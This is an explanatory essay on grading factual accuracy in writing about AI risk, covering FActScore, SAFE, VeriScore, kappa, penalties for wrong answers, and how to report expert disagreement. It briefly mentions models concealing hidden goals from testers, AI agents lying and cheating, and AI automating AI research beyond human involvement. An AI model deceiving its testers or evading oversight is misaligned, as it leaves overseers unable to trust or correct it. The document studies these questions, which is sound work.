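# Grading factual accuracy when experts disagree about AI risk

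## How factual accuracy is graded, and why AI risk is a hard case

Factuality grading means checking how much of a text is true and scoring the result. Newspapers have long paid people to check facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have created a new need for this work because they write fluent text that mixes true and false statements, and their developers want to know how often they make false ones. Other language models now do much of the checking.

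A *factuality rubric* is a set of written rules for when a statement counts as accurate and how many points it earns. A *model grader* is a language model that uses a rubric to grade a text. The *reference answer* is whatever the grader treats as correct, such as a date in an encyclopedia, a passage in a document, or an answer that a person wrote in advance.

Most grading methods need a reference answer for every claim, which makes writing about the dangers of advanced AI hard to grade. Informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. A *contested claim*, such as an estimate of this chance, is one on which informed experts give incompatible answers and no accepted method yet decides between them. A *settled claim* is one that accepted evidence or records decide, even if some people dispute it.

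### From a text to a score

The sentence "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553 until her death" contains at least four pieces of information: the two countries, the start of the reign and the end of it. If only one is wrong, marking the whole sentence true or false is misleading. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They instead grade each piece, which they call an atomic fact.

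Their method has three steps. People or a language model break the text into short statements that each carry one piece of information. A grader looks up every statement in a chosen source and marks it as supported or not supported. Then comes the sum:

score = supported statements ÷ all statements

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the results against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

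SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also splits a response into statements but checks them using Google instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE also rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone (a bare "the film" becomes the film's title) and drops statements irrelevant to the question. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a language model then runs up to five rounds of searches for each statement and labels it. The score is the share of supported statements among those labelled supported or unsupported.

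The choice of source matters even for mundane facts. Zhao and colleagues took 786 statements from biographies and had three people with full internet access check each one. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the statements, and SAFE matched it on 84%. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of FActScore's shortfall to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore counts a true statement about the director as an error.

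Google DeepMind's FACTS project is a later and stricter version. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives models a document and a request, then tests whether the response is supported by the document. One unsupported claim fails the entire response. The leaderboard averages the verdicts of three model graders to reduce the bias of any single one.

The rule for combining claims into a grade can change the grade a lot. Suppose a text makes ten claims, of which eight are supported, one is unsupported and one is irrelevant. FActScore's arithmetic gives 80%. SAFE's gives 89%, because it leaves out the irrelevant claim. The FACTS Grounding rule grades the whole text as inaccurate.

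None of these calculations detects omissions. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I that has high precision but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession, which is important to how she became queen. A text on AI risk could similarly make ten true statements that all come from one side. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) addresses omissions in its test of questions about images. Human annotators write a rubric for each question and mark some facts as essential. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the rubric, common knowledge, or the image.

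Splitting and checking is still the common design. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and several of its descendants as baselines. But *CREDENCE* (2026) cites research in which overly fine splitting harmed fact-checking. This could happen with claims about AI risk. "Some researchers think advanced AI could end humanity" is a true report of an opinion, but a careless split could reduce it to "advanced AI could end humanity", which is a different and contested claim.

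### What the method takes for granted

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind FActScore: whether the source supports a statement is "undebatable", every statement counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because that pairing nearly meets all three. In their limitations section, they rule out using FActScore on debatable facts or with sources that often contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues also chose topics that tend to produce verifiable statements rather than debatable ones.

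The later FACTS tests apply the same restriction when selecting questions. For a quiz on general knowledge, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators check each question and answer, with instructions to mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was disputed. The team removed questions that a simple correction could not fix. For a separate test of web search, the team kept only questions whose answers all three raters marked as correct, unique and unlikely to change in five years.

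This is a sensible way to build a quiz, but a high score is weak evidence about how a model handles contested claims, because the builders tried to remove them. Counting disputed claims as inaccurate is harmless when filtering quiz questions, but a rubric for prose that did the same would mark both "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" and "AI will probably not cause a catastrophe" as wrong.

FActScore measures whether a given source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately because they hold that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. This works well enough for a film credit, but when a claim is contested, the argument becomes one about which source to use, since a book by worried researchers will support sentences that a book by sceptics will not.

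### Cohen's kappa

Before trusting a rubric, researchers usually ask two graders to apply it separately and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because some of it would happen by luck. In the 1960s the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two graders each label the same 100 claims.

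| | B: accurate | B: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: accurate** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: inaccurate** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The graders agree on 85 + 5 = 90 claims, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each grader calls 90% of the claims accurate. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both choose "accurate" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both choose "inaccurate" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly, with 45 accurate and 45 inaccurate, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

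Real studies show the same gap. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two people labelled 269 sentences from news summaries by checking each against the original article. Having the original text makes this about as easy as grading gets. They agreed on 87% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.67.

There is no firm rule for how high kappa should be. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for medical researchers, finds this too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. She also describes a laboratory comparison with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555, and concedes that the laboratory's director cannot tell from kappa alone whether there is a problem. Part of the trouble is that the calculation of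 kappa assumes graders guess, and trained graders may rarely do so. She recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

Kappa can be low even when graders rarely take opposite sides. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges*, asked two evaluators to compare deliberately flawed answers, some by a human expert and some by an AI system. The evaluators took opposite sides on only 2 of 80 pairs, and most pairs ended in ties, yet kappa was 0.113.

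Kappa has a more basic limit when claims are contested, because it measures only whether graders agree with each other. Two graders who share a mistaken belief about AI can get a kappa of 1. Cohen wrote, in a line that McHugh quotes, that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

### Five kinds of sentence

Texts on AI risk are only partly contested. They mix at least five kinds of sentence, and each puts a grader in a quite different position.

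| Kind | Example | Is there a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of an event | "In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk." | Yes: the published statement |
| Report of belief | "The worried group's median estimate was 20%." | Yes, if someone asked the group and published the answers |
| Forecast | "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100." | Not yet |
| Claim about a mechanism | "Training can give a model hidden goals." | In part: experiments can settle narrow versions |
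| Value judgement | "Reducing this risk matters more than faster progress." | No |

The boundary between reports of belief and forecasts causes the most trouble. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics gave 0.12%. It is settled that the two groups gave those figures, which anyone can look up, but the claim that the chance *is* 20% is contested. A writer can turn the first kind of claim into the second by deleting three or four words.

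Graders can check some forecasts by waiting for the outcome. For example, "The company will release the model by March" will have a reference answer in March. Graders have no such answer for forecasts about the end of the century.

Claims about mechanisms vary in strength. An experiment might show that one training procedure gave one model a goal that it concealed from its testers. That would establish that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training or whether it would happen in much more capable systems. Texts about catastrophe usually depend on claims of these last two kinds.

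Existing rubrics handle value judgements better than the other hard cases. One of the instruction sets that Jacovi and colleagues tried has a label for sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings and questions. It has no label for forecasts or disputed mechanisms, so a grader would have to compare these with whatever document it had and label them supported, unsupported or contradictory.

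Many sentences also combine different kinds of claim. For example, "Because training can create hidden goals, the risk is high and governments should act" contains a claim about a mechanism, a forecast and a value judgement. Splitting such a sentence into separate claims helps, as long as the grader then treats each kind differently.

### A field before its first paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described fields with this sort of trouble in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. People who work from the same paradigm share rules and standards, so they seldom argue about fundamentals.

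The study of light had nothing like this before Newton. One school held that light was particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third that it involved something the eye gave out. Each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and either made special adjustments for the rest or left them for later. Without standard methods, every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much in response to rival schools as about nature. Similarly, before Benjamin Franklin there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* adds that schools in such a period may differ in their procedures and even their metaphysics, so they spend much of their effort arguing over first principles.

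Much of this applies to AI risk. Some people argue from the theory of goal-seeking agents, some from laboratory experiments, and some from the record of earlier technologies. Each group favours different observations, and they have no shared rule for weighing a striking experiment against a long history of false alarms. A more diligent grader would therefore not find the missing reference answer with another search.

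The comparison also fits badly in places. Many measurements in the field are routine. Researchers count how often a model gives false answers or breaks a rule, and they report confidence intervals that any machine learning laboratory could interpret, without rebuilding the subject from its foundations. AI systems also change from month to month, unlike the light that Newton studied. Even a good new theory would not settle the value judgements. Kuhn treated medicine, technology and law as special cases because they exist mainly to meet a need outside science.

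Kuhn thought that the early schools of electrical research did real work without a paradigm, so the lack of one doesn't mean that anything goes. Experimenters who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led them to invent the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. A paradigm also doesn't end all disagreement. After Franklin, electricians still differed over whether there was one electrical fluid or two, but they soon agreed that no experiment could settle the question and carried on with their work. In AI risk, people disagree about the answers and also about what would count as an answer, and the second problem is worse for a grader.

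### Consensus, majority and median

When a claim has no reference answer, writers who rely on expert opinion instead tend to confuse consensus, majority and median. A *consensus* is agreement among nearly all the experts. A *majority* is more than half of them. The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and it exists however much the experts disagree.

Suppose ten experts give these chances of an AI catastrophe this century: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5%, but only two of the ten gave that figure, and there is no consensus on the size of the risk. Eight put the chance at 1% or more, and seven put it at 10% or less. A writer can truthfully report either majority, and the two reports would leave readers with opposite impressions.

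"The median expert said 5%" is accurate, but "Most experts say 5%" and "Experts agree that the risk is about 5%" are false. The last claim is an example of *false consensus*, presenting a disputed claim as agreed among experts. The opposite fault is *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favours one.

### Five views on contested claims

People who write rubrics have to do something with the contested claims, and there are five main views on what:

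1. Grade only the claims that a grader can check, and give the others no score.
2. Grade how faithfully the text reports expert opinion, including how far the experts disagree.
3. Grade each claim against the weight of the evidence and of the relevant expertise, even where some experts dissent.
4. Ask for probabilities, and score them by what happens.
5. Let the grade itself record the disagreement, for example by returning a range of grades in place of one number.

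## First view: grade only claims that can be checked

On this view, an accuracy score should cover only settled claims. A grader reading an article on AI risk would check who signed a statement, what a survey found and what an experiment measured. It would skip both "AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2100" and the opposite claim.

The argument for this view is that a writer can look up a date marked wrong and see the mistake, but a grader who marks down a forecast for 2100 can only show the writer someone else's forecast. If such forecasts were graded, two graders with different opinions about AI would give the same article different scores, and a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant careless facts or an unpopular opinion. The problem grows when one model grades millions of texts and developers train new models on its scores, because the grader's opinion then spreads into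 whatever those models write. Leaving contested claims out of the score avoids this, and readers can still judge those claims for themselves.

### Benchmarks that leave disputes out

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, take this approach. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and it cites sources for every question. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so one that holds only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" passes. This standard works well for errors that the public believes and experts reject, but it gives a grader little help when experts disagree.

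SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, excludes disputes more directly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have "a single, indisputable answer". For example, a question writer had to ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, rather than where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to the broader question. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team dropped any question where the two answers differed or the second person thought the answer was open to dispute.

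When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the team concluded that about 3% still had real faults. In some cases reputable sources contradicted each other, for example on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Even so, *HalluLens* (2025) includes a similar test built from Wikipedia, and researchers were still testing new models on SimpleQA in 2026.

Long texts are harder to grade because nobody can choose their claims in advance. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticize FActScore and SAFE for extracting and trying to check claims like "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. It found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in fiction and 2.31 in continuations of recent non-fiction books. Human raters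 preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

The trouble comes at the next step. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 extracted claims with search results:

| Result of the search | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Evidence missing for at least part of the claim | 40% |
| Evidence on both sides | 2.2% |

VeriScore merges the last three rows into one label, "unsupported", so a contested claim that passes the filter lowers the score as much as a false one. If a text makes eight supported claims and two with evidence on both sides, its precision under VeriScore is 80%. A grader who followed the first view consistently would exclude the two contested claims and report eight out of eight.

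Claims about causes are especially hard to verify. Search results often confirm each half of such a claim without stating the link between them, as with the claim that a championship win "solidified" a fighter's reputation. Many claims about AI risk have this form. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of "verifiable" is only a working one, though later projects have mostly kept it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, adds that a claim should be checkable against reliable sources such as Wikipedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the grader.

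### When naming two answers counts as an error

The instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) give a good idea of what happens if a contested question reaches a grader built for settled ones. The study tests methods for measuring how unsure a model is, using 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without more information.

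GPT-5 grades the responses, with different instructions for each kind of question. For single-answer questions, a response that offers several candidates, such as "X or Y" or "maybe X or Y", is incorrect unless they are all correct. For questions with several acceptable answers, any item from the list is accepted. For vague questions, the model being graded should ask what the user means or decline to answer.

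The single-answer rule makes sense for the questions it was written for. Someone who says the capital of Australia is "Sydney or Canberra" doesn't know the capital. SimpleQA's grader similarly marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it.

Suppose the question is "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100?" and the grader's reference answer is 5%. One response is "5%". Another is "Informed estimates run from below 1% to above 20%, and there is no accepted method for choosing between them." The rule gives the first response full marks and marks the second incorrect, even though the second is better informed.

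None of the three sets of instructions fits this question. The question has no list of acceptable answers, and asking the user for clarification wouldn't help much. A grader would probably treat it as a single-answer question because it is clearly worded and asks for one number.

Supporters of the first view can say that this is why contested questions should never reach the grader. But then the grades depend heavily on how the questions are sorted, and models may not sort them unprompted. The five models that Goloburda and colleagues tested asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of the vague questions. For the rest, they nearly always picked an interpretation and answered. Those models were answering questions rather than grading, but the result is a reason to write the sorting rule into the rubric.

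### What a wrong answer should cost

A test also has to decide how to treat a model that declines to answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and no answer earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Penalty *c* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at *p* = 0.6 |
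|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

When *c* is 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When *c* is 3, a model that is 60% sure should say "I don't know", while a model that is 80% sure would gain an expected 0.2 points by answering.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so a model that always guesses looks better than an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. The team's remedy is to state the threshold and the penalty in the question. (They print a penalty of 2 beside the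 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tests this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so its score would drop on a leaderboard with no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

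This is good evidence that a test of factual accuracy should let models abstain. It helps less with contested claims, because a grader can subtract *c* only after establishing that an answer is wrong. For a forecast about 2100, the grader would need a substitute for the outcome, most naturally a trustworthy estimate of its probability.

### Are the probabilities good enough to grade against?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no such estimate exists for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about government, and they don't object to academic forecasting. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number alone doesn't provide one. Losing a point on an accuracy score is far less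 serious than losing a freedom, but a writer who is marked down can still reasonably ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

*Inductive* estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and it gets harder the more unusual the event is. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

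*Deductive* estimates come from a theory of how the thing works. Asteroid risk is unusual because scientists have good data for this kind of estimate, which AI forecasters lack. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much weaker, and even a correct estimate would not show how likely loss of control is.

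*Subjective* estimates rest on the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them guesses. They point to a months-long tournament in which high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times larger than low ones from superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any record can show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the more accurate forecaster ahead under one common scoring formula, and about a trillion under another.

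Those numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either formula. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. That would be a very large tournament, but someone could run it. The objection about reference classes is harder to answer, because someone who forecasts rare floods or coups well might not forecast AI well.

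The essay gives the first view solid support for declining to grade "The risk is 20%", and equal support for declining to grade "The risk is practically zero", which has no better basis. Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more closely because people use them to justify restrictions. That may be fair in a policy debate, but a grader would have no reason to do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy. Under the first view, these forecasts can also be graded when the date arrives. But making a forecast checkable can make it less interesting. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%, on a question that defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and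 Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy.

### How long to wait for the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI risk and is much more worried than they are. But in *Science and speculation* (2026), she writes that she had more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her worries did. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative. Science similarly excludes many kinds of evidence that an ideal reasoner would use, which makes it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus.

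In return, people who start from very different assumptions get a body of facts they can all accept. Rules such as peer review also guard against bias better than trusting individuals to be virtuous. Cotra expects that loosening these standards in policymaking would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation.

Cotra worries that AI may not leave enough time. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants did not want to be assigned to work without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on. She thinks conservative standards of evidence "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI. She also hopes agreement could form much faster than it did on climate change,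 because researchers now have real AI agents to study and public examples of them lying and cheating.

Her argument doesn't refute the first view, but it does show a drawback. In 1950, an accuracy score based on this view would have given Arrhenius's supporters no credit and his critics no penalty. Cotra insists that "speculative" shouldn't mean "dismissible", and a grader can respect that by labelling a claim "not graded" instead of "unsupported". The list of contested claims also needs frequent review, or mistaken claims will remain ungraded after the evidence has come in. Anyone who dislikes a finding has a reason to prolong the dispute, because contested findings aren't scored.

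### Confidence at no cost

The most serious problem with the first view is that it lets a writer say anything about a contested question without losing points. Three articles could each make the same ten correct statements about published research. If one then adds that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050, another that AI poses no danger at all, and the third that experts disagree and the question is open, all three still score 100%. Someone who bluffs on a SimpleQA question risks a wrong answer, but here neither bluffing nor abstaining changes the score.

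There is some evidence that models become overconfident when a reward doesn't discourage it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models only on whether their answers are right often worsens their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Such training can also lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. This is only indirect evidence against the first view, because that training rewards lucky guesses, whereas under the first view an ungraded claim earns nothing whether it is bold or cautious. The accuracy score wouldn't encourage overconfidence, but it also wouldn't discourage it if something else encouraged it, such as users who prefer confident answers.

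Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains an example of the problem. They argue that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, then write that policies restricting AI development "are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They give no number and leave the argument for a later essay. A reader asked in the comments whether the same uncertainty applies to their claim too. Under the first view, neither their claim nor its opposite would affect an accuracy score.

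One partial remedy is to publish how much of the text the score covers. If an article makes 25 claims and a grader can check 10 of them and finds 9 correct, the result would be "90% accurate on the 40% of claims checked". Readers would then know that most of the article went ungraded, but they still couldn't tell whether the other 15 claims were careful or reckless.

A grader can also check claims about the evidence. "Researchers have proved that AI will wipe out humanity" is false because no such proof exists, and a grader can mark it wrong without taking a position on the risk. This check doesn't cover the unqualified sentence "AI will wipe out humanity by 2050", which makes no claim about the evidence. To mark that sentence down, a rubric would have to require writers to signal when a claim is contested, and the grader would need to know what the experts think.

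## Second view: grade how faithfully a text reports expert opinion

The second view requires writers to signal that a claim is contested. "AI will wipe out humanity by 2050" loses points because it presents a disputed forecast as fact, and the writer can fix this by saying who believes it. The grader then checks whether the text correctly reports who holds the belief, how many people do, and why.

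The argument for this view is that graders can check a report of what experts believe against a reference answer, even when people disagree about whether the belief is true. A grader who fears AI and one who dismisses that fear can check the report against the same survey and give it the same grade.

Under the first view, graders can also check reports of expert opinion, but only when a writer includes them. The second view requires these reports for contested claims, so a writer who confidently asserts such a claim without reporting expert opinion will usually be marked down.

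Readers arguably get more from such a text too. If they know that specialists are split, and over what, they can judge how far to trust any one of them. Some evidence from politics suggests that people want this kind of information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. In only about 0.01% of US conversations did people ask for advice on whom or what to vote for. They more often asked for things like where a candidate stood on an issue. But someone who asks about AI risk may be more interested in the answer itself.

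### From an assertion to an attributed claim

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, shows how the conversion works. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses from members of CFR and of a network of foreign policy institutes. One question was about who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. A writer could start with a bare assertion and add one piece of information at a time:

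| Added | The claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "In 2035, only a few actors will be able to build the most advanced AI." |
| A holder | "Some experts expect that only a few actors will be able to build it." |
| A named group and a number | "In a CFR survey of foreign policy experts, 46% expected this." |
| A date | "They answered between April 30 and June 16, 2026." |
| The question | "They moved a slider between 'two to three actors' and 'dozens of actors'." |
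| The spread | "The other 54% favoured the 'dozens' side, and only 10% answered near the middle." |

The wording in the second row is too vague to stop at. "Some experts" is true if two of them agree, so a writer can hardly get it wrong, and a grader should give it little credit.

Naming the group matters because a different group might have answered differently. Of the CFR respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 41% were 65 or older. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only a few actors to have the most advanced AI, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 or older. Combining the two younger groups, about 57% expected this, so excluding the oldest group reverses the majority.

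Respondents picked a point from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between two predictions, so in the 46%, someone who was barely on one side counts the same as someone at the far end.

The spread of answers shows whether a single number summarizes them fairly. Answers to this question formed two clusters, so the median probably lies near the middle of the scale, where few people answered. On a second question, about whether countries will follow common rules for AI, more than 80% of respondents were on the same side, so the median (29 on a scale where 100 means full coherence) describes the group quite well.

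The last thing to add is the reason for the split, though the survey offers weaker evidence for this. Brandt and Segal offer two guesses. Respondents may disagree about scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. If that pattern continues, advanced AI will stay expensive and few will be able to build it. Respondents may also have understood "diffusion" differently, in which case part of the dispute is only about what the word means.

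The short summary that CFR published in July 2026 gives the explanation about scaling laws but omits the one about the word. It also states that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". In the full results, more than 70% thought that an accident or a binding treaty would push countries towards common rules. Someone can believe that an accident would have this effect without believing that it is the most likely cause of change. A strict grader would mark the summary down, even though Brandt and Segal wrote both versions.

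### Choosing the voices

A text can attribute every claim correctly and still mislead. Suppose an article accurately quotes three researchers who expect AI to take over AI research soon. The writer also interviewed three researchers who don't expect this, but left them out. A grader who checks one claim at a time would give the article full marks.

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with this problem for more than two decades. Their neutrality policy requires them to attribute opinions to whoever holds them and not to state seriously contested claims as facts. It discourages vague attributions such as "many people think", because readers can't tell which people or how many. Under a related guideline, an editor who claims a consensus, such as that most scientists hold a view, needs a reliable source that directly says so and can't just cite a dozen scientists who agree.

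Under the policy's rule on *due weight*, editors should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever its popularity with the public or with editors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a rough test in 2003. An editor should easily find a majority view in standard reference works, and should easily be able to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view held by a tiny minority usually doesn't belong in a general article, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't give equal space to people who think it is flat.

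The weight a text gives a view depends only partly on how much space the view gets, so a grader who only counted sentences would miss other ways of favouring it. An editor can also put the view first, describe it in more detail, or place a rebuttal straight after its rival.

Automated fact-checking has a label that partly overlaps with this approach. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC*, a set of 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each claim into questions, answered them with evidence from the web, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Unlike VeriScore, AVeriTeC separates claims with evidence on both sides from false ones.

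The fourth label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. The article with three one-sided quotations would get this label. So would "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100", if a grader treated the arguments on each side as evidence. A rubric for AI risk would need separate labels for unfair selection and for disagreement among experts, because a writer who openly reports a dispute has done nothing wrong.

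### Twenty-five researchers

Due weight is also harder to apply to AI risk than to the shape of the Earth, as a set of interviews shows. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes what 25 researchers said in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. The fear is that AI systems will build better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

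Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how it might happen. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because such ideas are hard to recognise in advance.

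The interviews are much better than the CFR survey at explaining why experts disagree. A former company researcher said people at AI companies had watched AI improve quickly and seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture of scepticism formed by decades of broken promises about AI. Some participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies. More sceptical participants added that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

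These explanations are a problem for a rule based on published views. One PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another believed that most AI researchers don't think about the problem at all. The published literature could therefore understate academics' concern if worried ones keep quiet, or overstate it if unworried ones see nothing to write about, and a grader who relied on it wouldn't know which.

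The number of experts who agree can also mislead, because they may not have reached their views independently. Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views to their own. If seven people at a few companies have learned from the same discussions and internal results, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between seven people who worked separately.

It is accurate to write "twenty of 25 researchers interviewed" but not "80% of AI researchers", because the interviewees were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", so they had an unusual interest in the subject. Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus.

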